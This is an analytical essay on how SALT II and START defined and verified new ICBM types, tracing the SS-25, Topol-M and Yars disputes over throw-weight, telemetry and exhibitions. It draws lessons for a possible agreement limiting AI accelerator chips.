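
The United States had watched the SS-13's test flights in the mid-1960s with much poorer equipment than it later had, and never obtained complete data on the missile's launch weight or throw-weight. Officials acknowledged this when explaining why the first report said only "probable". More tests of the SS-25 could not fill the gap, so the United States needed either new flights of the SS-13 or figures from the Soviet Union.

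Encryption was the main obstacle with the SS-25. Estimates of how much telemetry the Soviet Union encrypted in its missile tests ranged from 30 to 98 per cent, and American officials said that encryption was most extensive on the SS-25. American ships that watched the end of the flights from the Bering Sea were also reportedly out of action for at least one test.

The SALT II rule on encryption was vague, but the Soviet Union had reason to know that the United States wanted throw-weight data left readable. In July and December 1978 it had heavily encrypted two SS-18 tests, including data that would have helped the Americans estimate throw-weight. Secretary of State Vance then gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a note stating that SALT should ban encryption that impeded verification, as it had in those two tests. Dobrynin accepted the note, although his government would not directly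 acknowledge that similar encryption would violate the treaty. According to the Carter administration, the Soviet side also said at the 1979 summit that there must be no encryption of information about characteristics the treaty limited, which included throw-weight.

When the Reagan administration complained in 1983, Soviet officials reportedly offered to discuss the matter if the United States would say which channels it needed. American officials answered that the Soviet Union already knew. That may have been true, but listing the channels would also have revealed American intelligence methods.

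The Federation, which doubted most of the administration's charges, thought the charge about encryption was probably justified. But encryption did not prove the charge about new types, because a state may encrypt a missile's telemetry to hide its accuracy, which SALT II did not limit, rather than its throw-weight. The Soviet refusal to publish the two throw-weights did not prove much either, because Moscow also refused to disclose the specifications of its other missiles.

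### How much error the American finding could survive

A rough estimate can still prove that two missiles differ if the difference is large enough. Let *r* be the estimated throw-weight of the new missile divided by that of the old one. Suppose that the true throw-weight of the new missile may be as much as a fraction *e* below its estimate, and that of the old missile as much as a fraction *f* above its estimate. The smallest possible true ratio is then

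*r* × (1 − *e*) / (1 + *f*).

If this is greater than 1.05, the new missile fails the five per cent test even when both errors favour its owner.

To use invented numbers, analysts might estimate an old missile's throw-weight at 800 kilograms and believe they could be wrong by 15 per cent in either direction. They have better data on the new missile, so they could be wrong by only 10 per cent.

| | Estimate 50% above the old missile | Estimate 6% above the old missile |
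|---|---|---|
| Old missile, estimate | 800 kg | 800 kg |
| Old missile, possible range | 680–920 kg | 680–920 kg |
| New missile, estimate | 1,200 kg | 848 kg |
| New missile, possible range | 1,080–1,320 kg | 763–933 kg |
| Smallest possible difference | +17% | −17% |
| Largest possible difference | +94% | +37% |

The analysts can be sure that the missile is new when the estimates differ by 50 per cent, although the true difference may be far from that. A 6 per cent difference between the estimates is too small for them to tell which missile is heavier.

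If both estimates are equally uncertain, an estimated difference of 50 per cent proves a violation as long as neither estimate is wrong by more than about 17 per cent. An estimated difference of 6 per cent proves one only if both estimates are accurate to within less than half of one per cent. The SALT II negotiators had chosen five per cent partly because they thought smaller changes would be difficult to detect from a distance, but that threshold was still too low for anyone to detect a small violation with confidence.

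The same test applies to Akhromeyev's reply. The SS-25 would have been legal if the American throw-weight estimates were about 18 per cent too low for the SS-13 and about 18 per cent too high for the SS-25. If the SS-25 estimate was correct, the SS-13's true throw-weight had to be about 43 per cent above the American figure. Errors of that size seem possible for the SS-13, which was last studied closely in the 1960s, but less likely for the SS-25 after two years of tests. However, the United States never published the uncertainty in either estimate.

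If the American method made every missile look 20 per cent too heavy, the error would cancel out in the ratio. An error that affected only one missile, such as a mistake about which parts of the old missile counted as payload, would distort the ratio, and Akhromeyev may have relied on a technicality of this kind.

An inspector who has an AI chip can time its calculations and should get a much more precise result than any telemetry analyst could. A government that has to infer the chip's speed from press reports or the performance of finished AI models would be closer to the position of the missile analysts. The threshold for a new chip should therefore depend on the access the agreement gives. A threshold of five per cent might work with samples in a laboratory, but without them it would lead to the same kind of dispute. The inspectors would also need a sample of the old chip, or a record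 of tests made while it was still available.

### Deployment and the end of the SALT II limits

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-25 while the two governments were still arguing about it. State Department officials said in late 1984 that they had seen signs of deployment, and in 1985 the Soviet Union told the United States that it was deploying the missile. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger confirmed the deployment in October 1985 and called it "an unquestionable violation". On 1 June 1986 he said that 72 SS-25s were in place and that each one violated SALT II.

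SALT II would have expired by that date even if it had been ratified. In June 1985 Reagan had offered the Soviet Union more time to correct what he considered violations and said later American decisions would depend on its conduct.

According to the White House directive, President Reagan gave up the SALT limits on 27 May 1986 mainly because of the continuing pattern of Soviet violations. The SS-25 was only one of several causes, since the pattern also included encryption and a large radar in Siberia that the United States said broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. At the Soviet Union's request, the two sides held a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission in July. The American delegation said that, if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union did. The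 Soviet delegation rejected a proposal for mutual restraint along these lines.

The Soviet Union kept the SS-25 in service, and the United States went over the SALT II limits on 28 November 1986, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

Many American strategists did not object to missiles of this kind. A missile with one warhead is a less attractive target than a missile with ten, and a missile on a truck is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so both sides have less reason to fire first in a crisis. The Scowcroft Commission, a panel that Reagan had appointed to advise on missiles, favoured moving toward small single-warhead missiles, and the United States was developing one, the Midgetman. It would have been the second new American type, after the MX. In June 1986 officials said the programme did not break SALT II because the missile was still far from its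 first flight test.

The Federation concluded from this that the SS-25 did not threaten American security. Weinberger disagreed and called it very accurate and very dangerous. Whoever was right, the missile had helped to end an existing agreement, although both sides might have welcomed it under a new one.

### What the Soviet Union declared in 1990

The Soviet Union finally gave throw-weights for both missiles in the START data memorandum, with data as of 1 September 1990. According to the US government's commentary, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides treated these figures as agreed, unlike most of the memorandum's entries.

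Later data show that the SS-25's throw-weight figure in 1990 was between 1,000 and 1,200 kilograms. In January 2009 Russia's 180 deployed SS-25s had a combined throw-weight of 216 tonnes, or 1,200 kilograms each, according to the State Department. The 1990 figure could not have been higher, because START used the greatest throw-weight that any missile of the type had shown in a flight test, so the figure could not fall. START also let the throw-weight of an existing type rise by at most 21 per cent, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* explains. Since the treaty rounded throw-weights to the nearest 50 kilograms, the lowest possible figure for 1990 was 1,000 kilograms.

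The State Department's summary has no entry for the SS-13, but the throw-weight it needed for the Soviet claim to hold can be calculated from this range. For the SS-25 to pass as a modification, the SS-13's throw-weight had to be at least 952 kilograms if the SS-25's was 1,000, or at least 1,143 if the SS-25's was 1,200. If the American estimate of a 50 per cent difference was right, the SS-13's throw-weight was only about 670 to 800 kilograms.

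Figures declared under START cannot settle the SALT II dispute by themselves, because START defined throw-weight differently. For missiles like these two, throw-weight under START was the weight of everything that separated from the final stage at or near the end of that stage's burn, including test instruments but not the protective nose cover.

This change could have widened the gap between the two missiles. The SS-25's aiming equipment was on its bus, which separated from the final stage and so counted under START. The SS-13 had no bus. If its aiming equipment stayed attached to the final stage, START would have left it out, while SALT II might have included it. The Soviet Union could then have declared a low figure for the SS-13 under START and still argued for a higher one under SALT II. The SS-25 could also have become heavier between its first tests and 1990.

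START's throw-weight figures don't make the charge about the reentry vehicle any easier to settle, because they combine the reentry vehicle's weight with that of the rest of the payload.

START listed the two missiles as separate existing types (US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, 1991). The Soviet names, RS-12 for the SS-13 and RS-12M for the SS-25, still reflected the old argument that the SS-25 was a modified SS-13. But by 1991 Moscow lost nothing by agreeing that they were different types, because the limit of one new ICBM type no longer applied, so the listing is weak evidence that the SS-25 had been a new type under SALT II.

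## START: a new definition, a timetable and a tape measure

By the middle of July 1991, American and Soviet negotiators had settled every issue in START except how much a missile had to change before it became a new type. An American participant described the last weeks in an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. The Soviet Union had refused to let throw-weight count in the definition, although the participant thought it the best measure of what a missile could do. President George H. W. Bush wanted to finish the treaty quickly and wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev listing the concessions he was ready to make, which dismayed the American team in Geneva. Bush and Gorbachev then settled the definition themselves at a lunch after an economic summit in London, agreeing that throw-weight would count only if it rose by at least 21 per cent.

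The participant disliked Bush's haste and presented the 21 per cent threshold as a Soviet win, because a missile could gain that much throw-weight before it counted as a new type. That complaint would have made sense under SALT II, which banned almost all new types of ICBM. START mostly permitted new types and gave their owners certain advantages, so a high threshold also made those advantages harder to get.

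### The new definition

Under the treaty's annex of definitions, which the US State Department published, a missile counted as a new type only if it differed in at least one of six listed ways from every type that either side had declared before.

| Characteristic | Difference that made the missile new |
|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change |
| Propellant in any stage | A switch between liquid and solid |
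| Launch weight | 10 per cent or more |
| Length of the missile without its front section, or of the first stage alone | 10 per cent or more |
| Diameter of the first stage | 5 per cent or more |
| Throw-weight | An increase of 21 per cent or more, together with a change of 5 per cent or more in the length of the first stage |

The missile's length excluded the front section, the part of the payload that holds the reentry vehicles, so a longer nose could not make an old missile count as a new type. According to the US commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the length of the first stage for this purpose was essentially the length of the solid motor, or the combined length of the liquid propellant tanks. An owner therefore gained nothing by inserting an empty section.

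A decrease in size or launch weight could make a missile new, as under SALT II, but a decrease in throw-weight could not. Otherwise a state could have taken some of the payload off an old missile, shortened the first stage a little and claimed a new type with fewer warheads.

The missile did not have to differ from every earlier type in the same way. It could have more stages than one earlier type, a different propellant from a second and a wider first stage than a third. But a state had to measure the increase in throw-weight and the change in first-stage length against the same earlier missile, rather than using a small missile for throw-weight and a different one for length.

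Under SALT II, a long list of old missiles made it easier for a state to pass off a new design as a modification, because the design had to resemble only one of them. Under START, such a list made it harder to claim a new type, because the state had to show that its missile resembled none of them. START named the existing types, and its data memorandum kept the dimensions of types that a side later retired. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* gives the need for a baseline as one reason for keeping those dimensions.

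START also had a class between the unchanged missile and the new type, called a "variant". The owner had to declare a variant if a dimension differed by more than three per cent from that of another missile of the same type, but not by enough to make it a new type. The owner could also choose to declare one for a smaller difference. A variant did not get a new warhead number, but the owner had to report it within five days and exhibit it.

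The following invented cases show how far the two treaties differed. Each starts from an existing light ICBM, and any changes not mentioned are too small to matter.

| Change | Under SALT II | Under START |
|---|---|---|
| Launch weight rises 6% | New type | Same type |
| Whole missile and first stage become 4% longer | Modification | Variant |
| First stage, the widest part, becomes exactly 5% wider | Modification | New type |
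| Throw-weight rises 15%, first-stage length stays the same | New type | Same type |
| Throw-weight rises 25%, first stage becomes 6% longer | New type | New type |
| Throw-weight rises 25%, first stage becomes 2% longer | New type | Not allowed |

The last missile was illegal because START also capped growth in the throw-weight of existing types at 21 per cent. Its throw-weight had grown too much for an existing type, but the missile did not meet the definition of a new one.

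An agreement on chips could use a category like START's "variant". Doubling an accelerator's memory without changing the die might not justify a new entry in the counting rules, but the other side could still learn about the change and examine a sample.

### Why a state would want a new type

START counted each existing missile type as carrying a set number of warheads, which the owner could never raise. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* also barred each side from testing or deploying a missile with more reentry vehicles than that number. The SS-25 counted as one warhead, so it had to stay a single-warhead missile. If Moscow wanted a similar missile with three warheads, it had to develop a new type.

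A state could lower the number of warheads counted for an existing missile type, but only under strict conditions. It could do this for no more than two types, in addition to one type on each side that had its own rules (the American Minuteman III and the Soviet SS-N-18). It could remove no more than four warheads from any missile. If it removed more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and build a new one.

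Using this right also restricted future missiles. If a state reduced a light ICBM that counted for ten warheads to six, none of its new types of ICBM could count for more than six from then on. The rule presumably kept a state from reducing the count on its old missiles to make room under the warhead ceiling for new ones that carried ten.

A new type avoided most of these conditions because it started with a number of its own, so the drafters wanted the owner to do real engineering work first. They also required that the launchers for a new type be incapable of firing any other type and, if the missile was mobile, that its launcher look different from earlier ones. A state therefore could not simply relabel a missile and leave it in the same silo.

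START did keep one ban on new types. Neither side could produce, test or deploy a new heavy ICBM, or increase the launch weight or throw-weight of an existing one. SALT II had drawn the line between light and heavy at the SS-19 without giving its weight. START drew the line in nearly the same place but gave figures: 106,000 kilograms for launch weight and 4,350 kilograms for throw-weight. Both were based on what the Soviet Union had declared for the SS-19.

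The change in incentives also made verification easier. In the dispute over the SS-25, the Soviet Union gained by withholding its throw-weight figures. Under START, a state that claimed a new type had to persuade the other side that the missile was different, so it had a reason to let inspectors measure the missile. The risk was now that the state would exaggerate the difference.

### The warhead number of a new type

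A new type counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles its owner had tested on it, or the number set by the 40 per cent floor if that was higher. Here are four invented missiles, each with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms, so 40 per cent is 800 kilograms.

| Most reentry vehicles tested | Lightest reentry vehicle | 800 kg divided by its weight | Floor | Missile counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
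| 4 | 150 kg | 5.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 250 kg | 3.2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 300 kg | 2.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 450 kg | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |

The first and third missiles count as carrying more warheads than they ever have. Their owner could avoid this by using heavier reentry vehicles, but would then have less room to add more later.

The rule can undercount what a missile is able to carry. The fourth missile counts for one warhead, but it has room for two of 450 kilograms each if about half its throw-weight can go to reentry vehicles, as in the modern designs that the US commentary describes. A new single-warhead missile could count as one whenever its reentry vehicle weighed more than a fifth of its throw-weight. SALT II had required half for existing single-warhead missiles with a device for aiming the reentry vehicle. START could be more lenient because it also let inspectors look at the front of deployed missiles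 and count the reentry vehicles, and because the owner could not legally test a second one.

The treaty calls for the nearest integer "smaller than the result" of the division, so on a literal reading, a result of exactly 4 would become 3. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 200 kilograms would produce that result. Chip rules with sharp thresholds would need to specify how to treat a chip exactly at the threshold, since designers can aim for it.

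The two sides also could not foresee every way of carrying warheads. If a new type had several reentry vehicles on a front section of a "fundamentally new design", they would decide in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission whether the 40 per cent rule applied. Until they agreed, the missile was counted as carrying only the number of warheads it had been tested with. To limit this exception, START allowed each side no more than two such types and required that the other side be able to confirm from a distance that the design was new.

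### Measuring throw-weight and limiting its growth

A missile can carry more over a short distance than over a long one, so a throw-weight means little without a range. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* set that range at 11,000 kilometres for a new ICBM. The owner calculated the greatest weight the missile could deliver that far, then had to demonstrate at least that much in a flight test. The greatest weight it demonstrated became the missile's official throw-weight.

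The owner used its own method of calculation, but the protocol fixed the assumptions. The calculation had to treat the Earth as a sphere that did not rotate, ignore the atmosphere's effect on the reentry vehicle, and start every stage with a full load of propellant. The owner could assume that no more than one per cent of the propellant remained unburned in a solid-fuel missile, or two per cent in a liquid-fuel one. Without this limit, an owner could have lowered the result by assuming that the missile wasted propellant.

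The first seven flight tests normally didn't count, which left designers free to experiment. But an early flight did count if its load exceeded the heaviest later one by more than 20 per cent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less. If the heaviest later load was 1,000 kilograms, for example, an early flight with 1,150 kilograms would not matter, but one with 1,250 would set the official figure. This stopped a state from testing a missile with a heavy load early and then declaring a light one.

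The 21 per cent cap on existing types was always measured from the initial figure, so a state could not reset the baseline after each increase. Two successive increases of 10 per cent would use up the whole allowance, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The protocol set no similar cap on new types, although they still had to stay below the heavy-missile threshold.

A second limit gave each side a reason not to exaggerate a missile's throw-weight. START capped the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes, a little over half the Soviet total in September 1990. If the Soviet Union claimed a throw-weight of 1,250 kilograms instead of 1,000 to make a missile count as new, 100 of those missiles would use up another 25 tonnes of its limit. The higher figure might also raise the minimum number of warheads counted for each missile. The United States was already well below the cap,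 so the cap would have deterred it less.

A state that claimed a missile as a new type because of its increased throw-weight normally had to demonstrate the increase over at least 11,000 kilometres, or at least 10,000 if the missile could not fly that far. The Soviet Union had already flown the SS-25 with its greatest load to more than 10,000 kilometres, so a slightly altered version flown over a shorter distance might have shown a large increase without much redesign. The negotiators therefore added a special clause requiring the full 11,000 kilometres for any missile whose throw-weight a state compared with the SS-25's.

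A chip's measured speed similarly depends on the test, because the same accelerator gives different results at different numerical precisions and with different programs. Two governments could measure honestly and still disagree about whether a chip was 21 per cent faster, so they would have to agree on the test before debating the threshold.

### From the factory to the exhibition

A missile of a new type was a "prototype" from its first appearance until its formal declaration. Prototypes did not count toward START's main limits, so the owner could change or cancel a missile before it counted. The American Small ICBM, a single-warhead missile also known as Midgetman, was a prototype when the treaty was signed. Neither side could deploy launchers for prototypes, or keep prototypes at submarine bases or the maintenance facilities of missile bases. A missile could remain a prototype for at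 most 20 flight tests.

The owner still had to tell the other side about the missile long before that. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* sets out the timetable:

| Deadline | What the owner had to provide |
|---|---|
| At least 48 hours before the first prototype left the factory | Length and diameter of the missile and its first stage; launch weight; calculated throw-weight; name and location of the factory |
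| At least 7 days before the eighth flight test | Greatest throw-weight shown in the first seven tests; calculated throw-weight at five ranges, with the assumptions behind it |
| At least 45 days before each of two special flight tests | Planned date, launch area and target area |
| The formal declaration: within 5 days of the twentieth flight test, or at least 30 days before the first deployment, whichever came first | Full technical data for the memorandum; place and date of the exhibition |
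| 15 to 30 days after the formal declaration | The exhibition |
| Within 5 days of the missile's coming under the main limits | Official throw-weight and the date of the test that set it |

The owner could also make the formal declaration early by announcing that the missile now counted, and then had five days to provide the data.

Suppose that the first prototype leaves the factory on 10 March. The other side must have the prototype's dimensions and weights by 8 March. If the eighth flight test is planned for 10 June two years later, the throw-weight data are due by 3 June. A twentieth test on 1 September of the fourth year would require a declaration by 6 September and an exhibition 15 to 30 days after the declaration.

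If the owner instead wants to deploy the first missile on 1 August of that year, it must make the declaration by 2 July, and the exhibition then falls between 17 July and 1 August. Together, the two periods meant that inspectors could always measure the missile by the day of its first deployment, and usually before it.

SALT II had required the side testing a missile to announce the dates of the first and last tests in the design period, but not the missile's size or weight. START required that side to disclose the size and weight before the missile's first flight. The other side's analysts could then compare those figures with what they saw in each test, though the missile might not be exhibited for years.

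The two special flights helped with this comparison. The owner had to make them at least 30 days apart, either during the year before the missile came under the limits or among its last five tests before then. The other side got 45 days' notice, which gave it time to position its ships and aircraft.

Mobile missiles had an extra deadline because they are harder to count. The owner had five days to declare whether a new ICBM would be mobile, starting from the first test from a mobile launcher, the eighth test from a fixed one, or the departure of the twentieth prototype from the factory, whichever came first. It could change the declaration later, but only if no missile of the type had been on a mobile launcher. If it abandoned a new missile, it had to report how many prototypes existed.

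All these messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanent communication link between the two governments. The receiving side had an hour to acknowledge each one. Most of the data did not automatically become public. Each side could publish most of the figures for September 1990, but the two sides had to consult each other about releasing later figures.

START tied its deadlines to events that were hard to hide. The other side could count flight tests and had a good chance of noticing a deployment. Outsiders could not count a chip's test runs in a laboratory, but a chip agreement could use the first shipment from the factory as a deadline. The first delivery to a data centre might be the equivalent of deployment. Outsiders would have to be able to see these events, or the maker would in effect set its own timetable.

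### What happened at an exhibition

At an exhibition, inspectors examined one missile of each type and one of each variant. Their purpose was to confirm that each missile's technical characteristics matched the declared data, not to find out how it worked.

For a new type of missile, the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Confirming the Dimensions of ICBMs and SLBMs* required the owner to show the first stage by itself and the assembled missile. If the missile was carried in and launched from a canister, the owner had to take it out and also show a canister, which could be empty. If the owner could not show the missile assembled, it showed the stages separately.

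An assembled solid-fuel missile could be inert, without live propellant, but the separate first stage had to contain its propellant, presumably so that inspectors measured a real motor and not an empty shell. If the owner claimed that the missile was new because of its length, the assembled missile had to contain propellant too. The drafters thus required the strongest evidence for the characteristic that the claim depended on.

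The host's escort chose the points at which inspectors could measure. An owner who wanted a missile to measure wider had little room to cheat by picking a bulge, because most of a missile is a plain cylinder and the inspectors could see where they were measuring. According to the US commentary on the inspection rules, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors who later came across a missile of that type in the open, without a cover or canister, could measure it only at the same points. A badly chosen point would therefore have been used again in later inspections.

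The U.S. State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists the simple tools each American inspection team brought: five 30-metre measuring tapes, ten 3-metre tapes, two pairs of calipers, three plumb bobs, and scales for checking how tightly they were pulling the tape. The Soviet teams' list was shorter and had no calipers. A member of the escort took the photographs, but inspectors could first check the picture through the viewfinder.

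They measured every dimension at least twice. If the two results were within one per cent of each other, they took the average as the dimension. If not, they kept measuring until two results agreed that closely. They could measure a diameter directly, calculate it from the circumference, or hang two vertical lines against the sides of the missile and measure the distance between them.

This was precise enough for the thresholds. On a first stage two metres wide, the five per cent threshold is ten centimetres, while two acceptable measurements could differ by only about two centimetres. The Americans who judged the SS-25 from a distance did not have that margin.

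Launch weight was harder to confirm because a tape measure could not be used. If an owner claimed a new type on this ground, the other side had the right to weigh both the new missile and the old one, or to determine their weights by some other agreed means. Launch weight includes the propellant and the payload, so the two sides would have had to handle a very heavy and dangerous object or agree on a way to add up the weights of its parts. The treaty did not specify a method but left it to the commission, which had to have one ready before the new missile was deployed. The commission later concluded an agreement on weighing procedures, which is number 38 in a list published by the U.S. Department of Defense.

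Under the throw-weight protocol, each side measured the other's throw-weight by national technical means, which in practice meant watching the tests and reading the telemetry. Inspectors never measured it at an exhibition, because they would have had to take apart the payload, including the reentry vehicles, which both sides wanted to protect.

The Soviet Union also had to display the two missiles from the SALT II dispute. For the SS-25, it had to show a separate first stage with propellant, the assembled missile outside its canister, and a canister. The assembled missile could be shown without propellant. The SS-13 was never to be shown assembled. Inspectors would measure its first stage by itself and its second and third stages joined. The United States accepted the same treatment for its Peacekeeper, which it showed only in separate stages.

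The Federation of American Scientists explains that the two sides agreed to hold these exhibitions before START entered into force so that they could check the original data early. If American inspectors had been able to use a tape measure in 1983, they could have settled whether the SS-25 differed from the SS-13 by more than five per cent in length or diameter. A clear difference would have proved the American case at once, but if the difference was small, the two governments would still have been arguing about throw-weight.

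### Reading the tapes of a test flight

Telemetry was another late dispute. The American participant in the *Engineer Memoirs* recalled that the Soviet Union had refused to exchange data that the United States considered essential for checking compliance. The two sides eventually agreed to much more than SALT II had required.

During every flight test, the testing side had to broadcast all the measurements it made on board. It could not encrypt them, jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. After the flight, it also handed over tapes of the broadcast and data needed to interpret them. With the tapes, the other side no longer depended on having a ship or listening post in the right place. If a tape was incomplete or too poor to use, the recipient had 60 days to complain.

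The ban set a numerical limit, which replaced the old argument about when encryption impeded verification. Each side could encrypt data or store it on board in up to eleven flight tests a year, but no more than four for some types, and a flight on which it did both counted twice. Other provisions restricted what it could encrypt. The United States could now object that a channel was missing without revealing which channels it relied on.

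The testing side still decided what to measure. It could leave out an instrument whose data would reveal too much, but then its own engineers would lose that data too. Engineers developing a missile need to know how it accelerates and how its stages perform, which is much of what an analyst needs to estimate throw-weight. The rule worked because the testing side could not easily withhold information without harming its own programme.

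Chip makers also collect detailed test results for their own use. A government could ask for copies, but it would have no broadcast to compare them with, and a maker could keep a second set of results. The government would therefore need to repeat some of the tests on a sample of chips.

### Weapons that fitted no category

All these rules applied to missiles that fit the treaty's existing categories. Under START, a strategic weapon outside those categories was called a "new kind", not a "new type". For example, a new ICBM with a wider first stage was a new type, while a weapon that reached another continent by quite different means might be a new kind.

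The developer of a new kind of weapon had to report it no later than 30 days after its first flight test, unless the two sides had already raised the weapon in the commission. The report had to describe the weapon and give the date of the test. The treaty did not require the developer to provide dimensions or weights, or to exhibit the weapon. The other side could raise a weapon it suspected of being a new kind, whether or not the developer had reported it.

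These rules gave the least warning about the least familiar weapons. The other side learned the size of an ordinary new missile before it left the factory, but might hear nothing official about a new kind of weapon until a month after its first flight. The negotiators could hardly have asked for much better data, since they could not list the characteristics of a weapon they had not imagined, but they could have asked for earlier notice.

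They did foresee one candidate, the boost-glide vehicle, which rides a rocket to high speed and then uses lift from the air to glide toward its target. According to the 1991 US commentary on the agreed statements, such vehicles might count as new kinds, depending on their design. Russia later deployed one, the Avangard, on an ICBM.

An agreement that covered only today's types of accelerators would have the same gap. A processor built on a different principle might not have a meaningful Total Processing Performance. A duty to report anything new that can train large AI models, however it works, would cover such a processor, though the two sides would still have to decide what limits to apply.

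### When the commission could not agree

Either side could call a meeting of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and the other had to attend. The commission's job was to resolve questions about compliance, improve how the treaty worked, and decide how it applied to new kinds of weapons. But it had no judge, so it could not rule that a missile was an old type if the owner insisted it was new.

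What happened during a deadlock therefore depended on the treaty's default rules, and these varied:

- If the two sides disputed a throw-weight, the figure that the owner had notified stood until they resolved the matter.
- If they could not agree on a fundamentally new front section, the missile counted for the number of reentry vehicles tested.
- If a state deployed a new missile before its eighth flight test, the two sides had to agree on how to determine its throw-weight, but the treaty supplied no figure to use in the meantime.
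- If the owner had not declared an ICBM as mobile by the deadline, it could not put it on a mobile launcher without the other side's consent, and then only if the missile counted for no more than one warhead.

The owner could lose little by waiting in the first two cases, but delay hurt it in the last, which gave it a reason to compromise. The drafters probably could not have applied the stricter approach everywhere, because either side could then have held up the other's missile programme by objecting to a number.

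The commission was more useful for practical problems. It could change the technical protocols without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or duties. The Defense Department lists at least 47 agreements, and those listed near the one on weighing missiles cover matters such as inspection equipment, telemetry procedures and the aircraft that carried inspectors. The two sides could agree more easily on how to weigh a missile or play back a tape than on whether one of them had broken the treaty, because both usually gained from a working procedure.

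## Topol-M, Yars, Avangard and Sarmat: the rules in use until 2026

Russia declared a new version of the SS-25, which Russians call Topol, on 18 October 1993, more than a year before START entered into force. The new version became known as Topol-M and appeared in START documents as the "RS-12M, Variant 2". In the 1980s Moscow had said that Topol was only a modified SS-13. It now described Topol-M in much the same way, as a modified Topol, but this time the treaty gave both sides figures to compare.

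### Topol-M as a variant

Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, set out the treaty data for both missiles in *Is RS-24 a new missile* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2007). His calculations imply the throw-weights below.

| Characteristic | Topol | Topol-M | Change | Needed for a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 3, solid | 3, solid | None | Any change |
| Launch weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +4.7% | 10% |
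| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% | 10% |
| First-stage length, as measured for this test | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −6.8% | 10% |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% | 5% |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% | +21%, with a 5% change in first-stage length |

Topol-M met none of the criteria for a new type. Several of its dimensions differed from Topol's by more than three per cent, so Russia had to declare it as a variant. It came closest to being a new type on throw-weight. Its first stage had changed by more than five per cent, so another ten kilograms of throw-weight would have made it a new type. START rounded throw-weights to the nearest 50 kilograms, so the true increase could have been between about 15 and 26 per cent.

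SALT II would have treated the same missile differently, since an increase of 20 per cent in throw-weight was four times what it allowed.

Podvig believes that the negotiators wrote START's definition so that Topol-M could pass as a variant. *15G65 Topol-M intercontinental ballistic missile (RS-12M2)*, a page on the specialist site Missilery.info, instead describes the treaty as strictly limiting what the designers could do. The dates fit either account. Bush and Gorbachev settled on 21 per cent in July 1991, and Russia announced the missile in late 1993, but its designers could have been at work well before that. In any case, Russia had little reason to want Topol-M classed as a new type, because it was to carry one warhead and Topol already counted for one.

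The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Exhibition of the RS-12M ICBM, Variant 2, for Silo Launcher*, an agreement signed in November 1993, allowed up to 15 American inspectors to examine the silo version of the missile before START entered into force. Russia had to send the missile's data at least 15 days before the exhibition. If the exhibition confirmed the data, Russia would not have to repeat the exhibition later.

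The results then went into the list of dimensions that inspectors used to recognise missiles. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Change of Size Criteria in Connection with the RS-12M ICBM, Variant 2*, signed in October 1994, gave 6.9 by 1.86 metres for the new variant and 7.4 by 1.80 metres for the SS-25. START's measuring rules were precise enough to detect the six-centimetre difference in diameter. Topol-M made its first launch from a silo that December.

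In the meantime, there was a dispute over Topol-M under a different treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors were stationed under the treaty outside the Votkinsk factory, where Russia built Topol-M. On 25 December 1993 Russia moved what it called a training model of the missile out of the factory and refused to let the inspectors use all their usual procedures.

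*The INF Treaty and New START* (Schneider, 2026) cites an official American report that found such exits "failed to comply with several provisions" of the INF Treaty. The two governments eventually agreed that inspectors would make only "selective" images of a canister's contents. Schneider, a long-standing critic of Russian compliance, himself calls this an amendment that the Senate never approved.

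### Yars and the ban on adding warheads

Because Topol-M was called a variant of Topol, it could carry only one warhead, which became a problem when Russia wanted to put several on it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Future of Russia's Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Force Clarified* (2005) suggested that Russia might need to have the treaty amended.

Russia instead presented the multiple-warhead version as a new missile, the RS-24, later known as Yars. It first flew on 29 May 2007. In July 2007, Podvig wrote that the RS-24 was a Topol-M with a new front section, which would carry no more than six warheads.

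He thought it could realistically qualify as a new type only if its throw-weight exceeded 1,210 kilograms, which would put it more than 21 per cent above Topol's. The first stage already differed enough in length. The 1,210-kilogram threshold was less than one per cent above Topol-M's throw-weight.

The argument therefore depended on which missile was the baseline. START compared a new missile with "an ICBM" of each earlier type, and Topol and Topol-M were both ICBMs of the same type. If Russia could choose Topol, it needed only about ten more kilograms of throw-weight. If it had to use Topol-M, no increase in throw-weight would have been enough, because the first stages of the RS-24 and Topol-M were apparently the same length. In that case, Podvig thought, the RS-24 probably already violated START.

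Using Topol as the baseline would have let Russia count changes it had already made for a variant and then add one small change. The drafters had wanted a new type to require more engineering effort than that. A chip agreement that recognised variants would have the same weakness unless it specified whether each variant became a new baseline. Otherwise a maker could improve a chip by just less than the threshold, declare it a variant, and then claim a new type after a trivial revision.

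Russia could settle the question later, because the RS-24 did not need an official throw-weight or warhead number while it was a prototype. It could remain a prototype for up to 20 flight tests.

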